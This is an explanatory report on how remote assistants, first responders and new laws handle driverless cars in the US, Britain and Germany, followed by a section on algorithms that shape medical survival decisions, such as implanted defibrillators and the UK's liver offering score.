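Waymo was the only company to say how many agents it has. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number on duty at any time at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That was one agent for every 43 cars in February, although no agent is responsible for a particular group of cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 by late November, so the ratio may no longer hold.

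About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences and are trained in US road rules. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US test and that distance lengthens the delay. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than distance, and that its two US centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. By Waymo's own figures, the delay is still 100 ms longer for its agents abroad. That hardly matters in an exchange that lasts several seconds while the car stands still, and Markey's office concedes that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

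All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff help. May Mobility argued that companies measure this differently and that the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" because its cars resolve most of them on their own, and it treated the detailed figures as trade secrets. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This shows that its cars have improved at handling these obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

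The missing figure, how often a car needs a human answer, would show how much of the driving depends on people. A shortage of agents would be an inconvenience if a car needed an answer once in 10,000 miles. But if it needed one every few miles, its safety record would partly reflect the agents' work and would be a poor measure of how the car performs without them. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

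### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

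Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause.

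Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, and it does, though more for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent proposes a path that crosses a cyclist's, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. In Austin, the agent told the car what it was looking at. The car had sent the question because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had no firm basis for rejecting the answer. Its sensors could confirm that the lane ahead was clear, but the reason to stop was not an obstacle in the lane.

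The wrong "no" sent the empty car past children boarding a bus, a much more serious mistake than a wrong "yes", which would have kept the car waiting for a minute or so.

Koopman describes a similar, earlier case from January 2024, when a Waymo car drove through a red light because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported.

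The Austin agent was in Michigan and the bus was standing still, so neither a foreign driving licence nor a fraction of a second's video lag, the two possibilities Markey's office raised, is a likely explanation. The problem wasn't new to Waymo, which had recalled 3,067 cars a month earlier to update their software after Austin's school district reported several of them passing stopped buses. The district reported another case on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

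### After a collision

Eleven days after the Austin error, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between that car and the large vehicle in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

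No remote human could have prevented this. An agent in Novi became involved after the impact and called 911, the US emergency number. The agent later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. A human taxi driver would have been expected to do much the same, but this car was empty.

Moving a car after a collision is itself a safety decision, as the Cruise case showed. Waymo told Markey that its cars send a collision alert designed to reach staff in about 100 ms, and that the cars are designed to pull over whether or not a person confirms the collision. Pulling over is safe only if the car can tell that nobody is trapped underneath. In Santa Monica, where the girl had walked away, the car followed an agent's directions when it moved.

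### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

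The cars coped for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) states in a filing to California's utilities commission that the requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

An example with invented numbers shows how fast a backlog can build. If 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 a minute. At 120 requests a minute, cars get an answer almost at once. At 170, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an agent. Waymo plans its staffing from forecasts of trips and mileage for each city and time of day. A power failure upsets these forecasts because hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at once.

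Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and some were ordinary traffic delays. After more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority reports that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled (SFCTA, 2026), but Waymo's filing shows that this must be the number of stops. The city counted at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand.

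SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to city staff. California has since required companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

A decision about the whole fleet cleared the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that he phoned Waymo's chief executive after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and that the company agreed to his request to take the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have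 had to free them in a particular order, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law. That is hard when the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power failure, so that cars there no longer need to contact an agent about a dark signal, its director of product management told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). In effect, Waymo made its system more robust by having cars ask for help less often. This is probably right for dark signals, since the cars had crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, but people now check fewer crossings in the conditions that first led Waymo to want these checks.

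City supervisors asked Waymo how many remote staff it has per car and by what date it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The company declined to answer either question.

### Is an assistant a driver?

The companies say that remote assistants have no responsibility for driving safety, because the vehicle does the driving. They rely mainly on a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, under which remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as driving. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed that Waymo's programme followed this document, but that does not establish whether the industry's definition of assistance is a good one.

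Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, thinks that "driver or assistant" is the wrong question. He divides the work into six roles, each of which someone can perform on site or remotely:

- **Operator:** continuously controls at least one part of the driving, such as steering. Tesla's staff do this when they move a stuck car.
- **Supervisor:** watches the system and has to notice when to step in.
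- **Decider:** answers a specific question or approves a plan when the system asks, as the agent did in the school bus case.
- **Responder:** deals with an incident that the system cannot handle, as the agent did in Santa Monica.
- **Standby:** stays alert and ready to take on another role. San Francisco ran short of these people.
- **Maintainer:** charges, repairs and checks the equipment.

A supervisor has to notice a problem, while a decider can rely on the system to flag it. Koopman argues that the decider is still responsible for safety. Asking the decider is useful only if the answer can change what the car does, and in that case the decider helps to cause the result.

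Miller defends remote assistance by comparing it to a taxi driver radioing a dispatcher. A car that never asked for help would either freeze or continue without enough information, and both would be worse. This is a good reason to have assistants, and Koopman also expects them to remain a normal part of the business. But it doesn't show that their answers are harmless. The school bus case supports Koopman on that point, because the car was obeying the law until the agent answered, even though the agent never touched the controls.

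Koopman wants states to require a suitable driving licence, recorded training, regular skill tests and a log of who answered each request. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, but California's latest rules for driverless vehicles cover remote operation, according to a California State Assembly hearing paper.

Germany's Road Traffic Act gives the remote role to a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person able to switch off the ADS while the car is in use and to approve manoeuvres. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a mitigated risk condition. It then proposes a way to continue and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly, but must evaluate its signals, switch off the system when the car indicates that this is necessary, and contact the passengers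 after a stop in a mitigated risk condition.

In practice this resembles a Waymo request, but German law places the duties on an identifiable person. The law also makes the companies' assurance a legal requirement, since the car must refuse a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. Like the assurance, the requirement works only if the car recognises the danger. The first UN rules for driverless vehicles, including UN Regulation No. 185, left remote assistance for later work, so countries that want duties like Germany's still have to write their own.

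## Who at the scene can stop or move a driverless car in an emergency?

People at the scene often see an emergency before the company's remote staff do, but few of them can move a driverless car. Passengers can request a stop, and bystanders can call for help. Police officers and firefighters can sometimes drive the car away manually, if it has driver's controls and the company unlocks them.

### Passengers and bystanders

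A Waymo passenger can press a button to request that the car pull over, and the car selects a place to stop. The passenger can also call the company's support staff from inside the car, and get out once it has stopped. These options are enough for someone who feels unwell or wants to leave early, but they help less when the car is blocking an ambulance, because the passenger cannot steer it and getting out does not move it.

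Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), lets "emergency response officials" direct a driverless car in an emergency. These officials include police officers, other first responders and emergency dispatchers. The section came into force on 1 July 2026 and gives passengers and bystanders no powers. If they cannot get the company to act, they can call 911, and the dispatcher has a legal right to a quick answer from the company.

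Bystanders may not think to call 911 when a driverless car stops in traffic. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) cites a January 2023 letter from San Francisco's county transportation authority, which thought it had heard of only a fraction of these stops, partly for this reason.

### Police officers and firefighters

Fire crews usually try to drive round the car first. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department says in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that this works if there is enough room. But some fire engines have ended up facing a Waymo car that detected the sirens and stopped. Stopping is reasonable on a wide road, but in a narrow street it leaves the engine stuck. Crews can also scan a QR code on the car to report the problem, but Elias says this works only some of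 the time.

If these attempts fail, someone has to reach the company or drive the car. Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda had to do both in late May 2026, after a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff neighbourhood of Dallas that killed three people and injured five. He found an empty Waymo car standing sideways in a street that fire engines needed.

KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes footage from Banda's body camera, in which he repeatedly tells the car to go forward and reaches in to grab the steering wheel. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* reports that he pressed a button for rider support. An assistant answered through the car's speakers and asked him to wait. More than thirty seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda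 offered to move the car himself, and the assistant asked for his agency and badge number first. Waymo eventually unlocked the car, and he drove it out of the street. The encounter took about three and a half minutes.

Waymo said the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area and was giving way to other traffic when Banda approached. The company also said other vehicles passed the car unimpeded. Banda said he could hear sirens and knew he had to clear the way. Both accounts could be true, because a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine.

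Banda, like the officer in Austin, had a steering wheel, but Zoox's purpose-built robotaxis don't have one. Even a car with full controls can't be driven without power. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that tow trucks had to remove several Waymo cars from San Francisco's streets around the Fourth of July, after their batteries died in heavy traffic.

Officers also need to know the procedure. In March, The Texas Tribune reported that San Antonio's police and firefighters had received training and quick-reference guidance on handling an unresponsive car and contacting the company. Dallas officials were still working out their protocols. Banda works for Dallas County, so a city protocol might not have reached him anyway.

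### How much harm have blocked responses done?

In a letter of 8 July 2026 to the developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that a car's inability to handle them is a "functional insufficiency", meaning a fault in the ADS that developers must fix. He called the developers to meetings by the end of the month and said the agency would continue to use its enforcement powers.

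The letter does not identify any company, incident or casualty, or give the length of any delay, so outsiders cannot check the pattern or tell whether interference has grown faster than the number of cars.

*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, describes a car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California. The Assembly Committee on Transportation says dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved during San Francisco's power failure in December 2025.

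| Emergency | Time | What the time measures | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass fire near Redwood City, August 2025 | About 30 minutes | A police officer getting into the car and moving it | Office of Senator Dave Cortese |
| Power failure in San Francisco, December 2025 | 53 minutes | One call to Waymo left on hold | Assembly Committee on Transportation |
| The same power failure | 40 minutes | Delay to an ambulance | County transportation authority |
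| Shooting in Austin, March 2026 | Under 3 minutes | The whole episode | Waymo |
| Explosion in Dallas, May 2026 | About 3.5 minutes | The deputy's encounter with the car | KERA News, from body camera footage |

Only the 40-minute figure directly measures how late help was. The others measure how long someone spent dealing with a car or a telephone line, which may have delayed the rescue by less than that or not at all. The evidence also varies in quality, since the Dallas figure comes from video and the Redwood City figure from a politician promoting a bill on driverless cars.

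No official is reported to have blamed a death or injury on the car in either Texas case. Austin's ambulance service saw no significant effect on patient care. In Dallas, the first fire crew had arrived within two minutes of the gas leak report and was about to enter the apartment when it exploded.

In August 2023, two Cruise robotaxis stopped in the right-hand lanes of a four-lane, one-way street in San Francisco where paramedics were treating a pedestrian hit by a car with a human driver. KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts* reports that the department blamed the robotaxis for delaying the ambulance's departure and called the delay a contributing factor in a "poor outcome". TechSpot adds that a police vehicle in another lane also had to move before the ambulance could leave. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching a hospital about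 2.4 miles away. Cruise denied that its cars had delayed the ambulance.

This appears to be the only death that officials have tied to driverless cars blocking an emergency response, and the evidence is weak. The fire department and the company disagree about whether the cars caused a delay. Even if they did, showing that the delay killed the patient would require medical evidence that the patient could have survived with earlier treatment.

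The evidence that driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews is much stronger than the evidence that they have caused deaths. San Francisco's fire department holds 31 internal reports of incidents involving them, and the Tribune reports that Austin has documented 230 issues with self-driving cars of all kinds. The shortage of proven deaths is only limited reassurance, because a patient who dies after a late ambulance may have died anyway, so a few deaths caused by delay could easily go unnoticed.

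### California's thirty-second rule

California's Section 38751 requires a driverless car company to run a free emergency telephone line for officials whenever its cars are on public roads, and to equip each car with a two-way voice device for officials standing near it. A human remote operator who knows the car's situation must be available on either within 30 seconds.

The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The section joins these abilities with "or", so a company could argue that it needs only one. Being able to immobilise the car would be of little use on its own when the car is already blocking the road.

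If a car has an onboard override system that lets someone at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the system in an emergency and train them to use it. The section does not require the company to install such a system. It also does not require access for paramedics, although the Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance. Paramedics count as emergency response officials, so a remote operator may still let them move the car.

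California's thirty-second rule limits only the time taken to answer. An operator could answer at once and then spend three minutes diagnosing a fault and checking a badge number. Much of the time in Dallas passed after the assistant had answered, so a similar delay could occur in California without breaking the rule.

Fewer of these rules apply to driverless lorries. Commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) do not need the voice device, and their makers do not have to give first responders access to an override, but the emergency line is still required. California began allowing heavy driverless vehicles only in April 2026. The section lets the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) write separate rules for them after consulting the highway patrol.

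Police can also report a traffic violation to the DMV by issuing the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The DMV can respond by reducing the company's fleet size, operating hours or operating areas. This may improve later behaviour, but it cannot clear the street during the emergency.

### Orders to avoid an area

Emergency response officials can also keep driverless cars away before the cars block anything. Under Section 38751, officials can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" with the street address, intersection or coordinates of the area and how long cars should stay away. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Officials can extend the order if the emergency lasts longer.

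A single message can redirect every car a company has nearby, whereas redirecting them one at a time would take far too long. The company has two minutes to instruct its cars, but the section sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a car that has already stalled may be unable to follow the instruction. After officials give notice that they want to send these messages, the company has 30 business days to tell them how, so a fire department that first gives notice during a wildfire may not find out in time.

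Some police operations move, so an address is little use for describing where they are. A driverless car has to recognize what the police cars are doing. Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, describes a San Francisco video of a Waymo car trying to get around police cars during a traffic break, in which officers use their vehicles to hold back the traffic behind them.

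### What happened to the compulsory override

Senator Cortese's bill, SB 1246, originally went much further than section 38751. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) still includes a summary of an early draft above the final text. The summary describes an override that would let first responders, company technicians and other trained people steer and brake any commercial driverless car by hand. Even a Zoox would have needed some kind of emergency steering control.

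Lawmakers weakened this requirement in stages. The 18 May version still required an override, but only for disabling the car, putting it in neutral so that people could push it, and turning it off. By July, a company could either fit an override or enable its remote staff to put the car in neutral, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

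The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Neither the compulsory override nor the emergency steering control survived. A commercial car without manual controls may instead rely on remote staff, who must be able to do one of three things:

- put it in neutral so that an official can move it
- make it move as an official directs
- turn it off and keep it still until an official says otherwise

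If nobody can relocate the car this way, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow truck. The act requires the state's police training commission to set standards for manual override training, even though no car has to have an override.

This arrangement works only while the car can communicate. The act requires companies to reserve enough network capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect to run at once. It excuses them from responding immediately if a wider telecommunications failure outside their control cuts a car off. An earthquake or wildfire could cause such a failure just when fire engines most need clear roads. The only option left would be to send a technician, who might have to travel through the disaster area.

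The act's main addition at the scene is a technician, whom the company must dispatch immediately when an official or a 911 centre asks. The technician must have the authority and ability to move or tow the car. The DMV has until July 2028 to adopt guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive. An earlier draft required them to arrive within ten minutes, regardless of traffic or geography. The Assembly Committee on Transportation thought a fixed maximum time set companies up to fail, because nobody can predict traffic in every case.

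When a system failure affects many cars, as in San Francisco, companies must tell local emergency dispatchers the location and status of the affected cars. They must also record their response times, which the DMV will use to publish quarterly statistics for each manufacturer. These statistics could eventually replace some of the anecdotes about delays.

A city or county can ask a court to fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, so the Austin and Dallas delays would both fall well short of the limit. The 30 minutes might not even have started for an official left on hold for 53 minutes, although the company would have broken the thirty-second rule. A company that fails to dispatch a technician or report a fleetwide failure faces a separate fine of up to $5,000 for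 each violation. None of these violations is a crime, whereas a human driver who obstructs first responders can go to jail, as NHTSA pointed out in its letter.

### Should every driverless car have an override?

An override in the car could work even if the company does not answer, its software has failed or the network is down. Cortese argued that emergency crews "cannot afford to wait" for understaffed remote teams. Associations of California's police chiefs, highway patrol officers and professional firefighters supported his bill. Officers at the scene can also see things a remote assistant may miss, such as a hose across the road or a second fire engine coming round the corner.

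The Texas cases give this argument limited support because the cars that officers drove away to clear both streets already had steering wheels. Banda lost time getting permission and help from the company. A law that only required a steering wheel would have changed nothing in Dallas. To save time, he would have needed a way to take control without waiting for a remote employee.

In comments on the bill's April draft, Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) argued that vehicle design is the responsibility of federal regulators and that rules should specify results instead of particular equipment or staffing. The Assembly Committee on Transportation warned that federal law might invalidate some of the bill's provisions, because states generally cannot set vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones. The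 industry's trade association asked legislators to wait and see how the rules taking effect in July 2026 worked.

The federal government has not filled the gap. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that the government was loosening rules for driverless cars while criticising them for obstructing first responders. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists proposed changes to several standards, including those for gear shifting and braking. With these changes, companies may no longer need exemptions for individual vehicles, which would probably make it easier to sell cars that nobody can drive by hand. The agency has also started work on national performance standards and safety guidance. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, has proposed a federal bill on company hotlines and training for first responders.

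Strangers could also misuse an override. A thief could learn how to use one that lets firefighters take control without asking the company, and someone who wants to frighten a passenger could immobilise the car with the passenger inside. There is little public evidence about how often people would do this. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required companies to report collisions, the assault or harassment of passengers, and other incidents.

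Waymo's request for a badge number in Dallas was a safeguard against this kind of misuse, but it took up time while a building burned. It may also be a weak safeguard, because anybody can read out a number and the check works only if the company can compare it with a reliable list. A physical key issued to fire and police departments would be faster and would not need a network, though people could lose or copy it. Companies could also vary the check with the risk, since letting someone push an empty car a few metres on level ground requires less caution than letting them drive off with a passenger.

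A better rule than either the early draft or the final act would specify a result, for example that trained first responders must be able to clear any driverless car from a road within a set time, even when the car has lost its connection. Zoox could comply with a protected switch that puts the car in neutral, and Waymo with a key to the controls its cars already have. Such a rule would address Reason's objection to prescribing equipment, but not the objection that only the federal government should regulate vehicle design.

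### Hand signals in Britain, emergency plans in Texas

Britain expects the car itself to follow instructions. It opened applications in spring 2026 for commercial pilot services without a safety driver, and published *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) on 31 March to prepare first responders. A pilot car must be able to recognise the usual signals, such as blue lights, sirens and hand signals, from people with legal authority to direct traffic. These people include the emergency services, national traffic officers, border officials and workers directing traffic at roadworks. If the car recognises and follows these signals, an officer can wave it out of the way without calling anyone.

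The guidance is less strict than California's law about cars that do not respond. It recommends an emergency contact who is available whenever the cars are operating or parked in public, but sets no deadline for answering. It also recommends that companies tell first responders how to disable a car, move it and activate manual control, but does not require every car to have manual controls. An officer who takes control becomes liable for the car's movements until someone else takes over.

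Officers may first have to work out that the car has no driver. Britain does not require any external sign that a vehicle is automated, though the sensors on most pilot cars should be noticeable. Companies should give first responders a list of number plates, and police can look up a vehicle's status in a national database. These checks are easier during a planned road closure than when an officer is responding to a fire.

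Texas has focused on what companies must prepare in advance. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. An officer can use a plan to find out whom to call and how to move the car, as San Antonio's quick-reference guidance already allows. The plan's value depends on whether the instructions reach people like Banda and still work when the company's system has a fault.

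Britain based its requirements for the automated driving system on a draft of the UN regulation for driverless vehicles. UN guidance deals with instructions from a "road safety agent", which the British document defines as a person directing traffic, enforcing traffic laws or responding to traffic incidents. The definition depends on what the person is doing, so it covers a firefighter waving cars away from a hose as well as a uniformed traffic officer. Read literally, it could also cover a bystander who starts directing traffic after a crash. British law is narrower and requires the person to have authority to direct traffic. A car that waits for a recognisable uniform is harder to misuse than one that obeys anyone who waves confidently, but it may ignore the only person there who is trying to clear the road.

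## Which medical decisions about survival do algorithms already shape?

Algorithms already help decide who gets an electric shock to the heart, a donor liver, urgent treatment or more weeks of paid care. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock without anyone approving it first. Most of the other systems produce a score, warning or prediction that has an effect only if a person or institution acts on it. The table lists the most autonomous system first.

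| System | What it produces | Who receives it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | An electric shock | Nobody beforehand | The shock goes ahead |
| Liver offering score | A ranking of patients for one liver | The hospital of the patient at the top | The offer moves down the list |
| Ventilator triage score | A priority number for each patient | A triage officer or committee | Patients keep the ventilators they have |
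| Sepsis alert | A warning about one patient | Nurses and doctors | Care continues as before |
| Emergency department software | A suggested level of urgency | The triage nurse | The nurse's own judgment stands |
| Health chatbot | Advice on how soon to seek care | The patient | The patient stays at home |
| Disaster robot | A list of each casualty's injuries | The rescue team | The casualty waits |
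| Insurer's prediction tool | An expected length of stay | The insurer's staff | Payment continues until staff end it |

### Defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin and monitors the heart for rhythms that can kill. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and the patient usually loses consciousness within seconds. There is no time to ask a doctor, so the device follows a fixed sequence:

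1. An electrode picks up the heart's electrical signals, and the device measures the time between beats.
2. If enough beats come faster than a programmed limit, the device checks the timing or shape of the signals to tell a lethal rhythm from a harmless one, such as the fast pulse of someone running.
3. For some fast rhythms, many devices first try a short burst of pacing, which is usually painless and may restore a normal beat.
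4. If the dangerous rhythm continues, the device charges for several seconds and delivers a shock.

Doctors influence this decision in advance by programming the heart rate that counts as dangerous and how long it must last. A shock is inappropriate when the patient has no lethal rhythm. This can happen when the device misreads a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers, picks up stray signals from a muscle or receives false ones from a broken wire.

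*Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* followed patients at one centre for a median of more than four years. One in eight had an appropriate shock, and inappropriate shocks were about a fifth as common. The rate of inappropriate shocks depends heavily on the type of device. Some newer ICDs keep the electrode outside the heart and veins, which can make the heart's signal harder to read. In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, 7.1% of patients with one such device had an inappropriate shock within a year. An earlier version without the latest filtering software had a rate of 9.8% after one year and 17.5% after three, according to *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*.

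A needless shock from an implanted defibrillator is painful and frightening, and older studies linked it to a 1.5- to 2-fold increase in mortality. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes a newer analysis of five large trials, in which only the first appropriate shock was associated with a higher risk of death. This suggests that much of the link between shocks and death comes from the underlying heart disease that makes shocks necessary.

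*Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that 22% of the children in the study had inappropriate shocks. From about 2013, doctors raised the heart rate that triggers treatment, first to 220–230 beats a minute and later to 230–250, and made the device wait longer before treating. These changes could in principle have left a lethal rhythm untreated, but inappropriate shocks fell rapidly and the devices still caught the life-threatening rhythms.

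The defibrillators in airports and offices analyse the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and announce whether to shock, but most models deliver the shock only when a bystander presses a button.

### Ranking patients for a liver

The UK has too few donated livers for the people who need them. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that about 700 people were on the waiting list and that 69 had died in the previous year before they could get a liver.

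The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals for a system that allocates donor livers. Under need, the patient likely to die soonest without a transplant comes first. Under utility, it is the patient likely to live longest after one. Benefit combines the two, so priority goes to the patient who would gain the most extra life. Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has used benefit to rank most adults for livers from donors who died of brain injuries. If the donor died because the heart stopped, doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose the patient themselves.

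NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation by the public body that runs the scheme, explains how the Transplant Benefit Score works. For each patient, software draws two curves showing the chance of still being alive on each day of the next five years, one with this particular liver and one without a transplant. The area under each curve is the number of days the patient can expect to live during those five years. The score is the difference:

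Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor that go into the score. They include both people's ages, the patient's blood test results and the donor's cause of death.

Suppose two patients are waiting for the same liver. The figures below are median predictions for their age groups, from modelling based largely on people assessed at Scotland's liver transplant unit.

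| | Patient aged 60 or over | Patient aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive with the liver | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Expected days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Score | 1,336 | 712 |

The older patient gets the offer, although the two age groups were equally ill by the UK's standard measure of liver disease, with a median score of 56 in both. The formula also predicts almost the same survival after a transplant for both patients, so nearly all the difference comes from how long it expects each to survive without one.

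The five-year limit matters because a successful transplant can last much longer. For example, the older patient might live 12 years with the liver and one without it, while the younger might live 30 years with it and three without. The younger patient would gain 27 years and the older one 11, but the formula does not reflect this difference because it includes only the first five years.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group warned about this in 2015, before the scheme began. The developers had chosen to predict survival over five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues argue that people looking for bias pay too much attention to a formula's inputs and too little to what it predicts. Here, the prediction stops at five years,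 while the stated aim is to gain as much life as possible.

They also argue that the score mostly measures need, because it predicts that nearly everyone will do about equally well after a transplant. Simulations from before the launch support them. In these, NHS Blood and Transplant tested each goal on 1,287 patients and 629 donors from 2013. Ranking by need and ranking by benefit each left 48 patients dead or too ill for a transplant, compared with 93 under the old system. Ranking by benefit produced 5,262 years of patient survival, about 1.4% more than the 5,187 years from ranking by need.

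Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than those over 60, according to BBC News. The gap later grew to 156 days, as critics had feared. The Scottish modelling suggests that younger patients can score high enough for priority, but many would have to be extremely ill first. Some older patients could reach that score before they were ill enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the list. A liver specialist in Birmingham went somewhat too far in saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough, however ill they were.

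The formula also disadvantaged people with liver cancer. It used separate statistical models for patients with and without cancer and predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. As a result, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October 2022 to correct this.

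Those who run the scheme reply that it saves lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients lived longer after joining the list. The president of the British Transplantation Society told the BBC that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. This is true because the number of livers is fixed, but the original decision to stop counting survival at five years also favoured some patients at the expense of others.

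Later results are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The share has since ranged from 6% to 12%, over a period that includes the disruption of the pandemic. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the early improvement came from sharing livers nationally rather than from the new formula.

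The ranking determines who is offered a liver, but people still decide whether to accept it, so a patient at the top of the ranking may go without a transplant. A hospital has 45 minutes to answer, and the surgeon weighs the quality of the liver against the danger of waiting for another. Half of the patients who were offered a liver by name received at least two offers, and one received 34.

A formal review has since recommended larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes a September 2025 draft that would base the score on need and stop using age without adjustment, and could include quality of life. The charity represents people with a liver disease that often appears in their twenties or thirties. It supported these proposals and an appeals process, but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced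 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written some of the criticism of the formula, would help lead the work of putting it into practice.

### The ventilator scores of 2020

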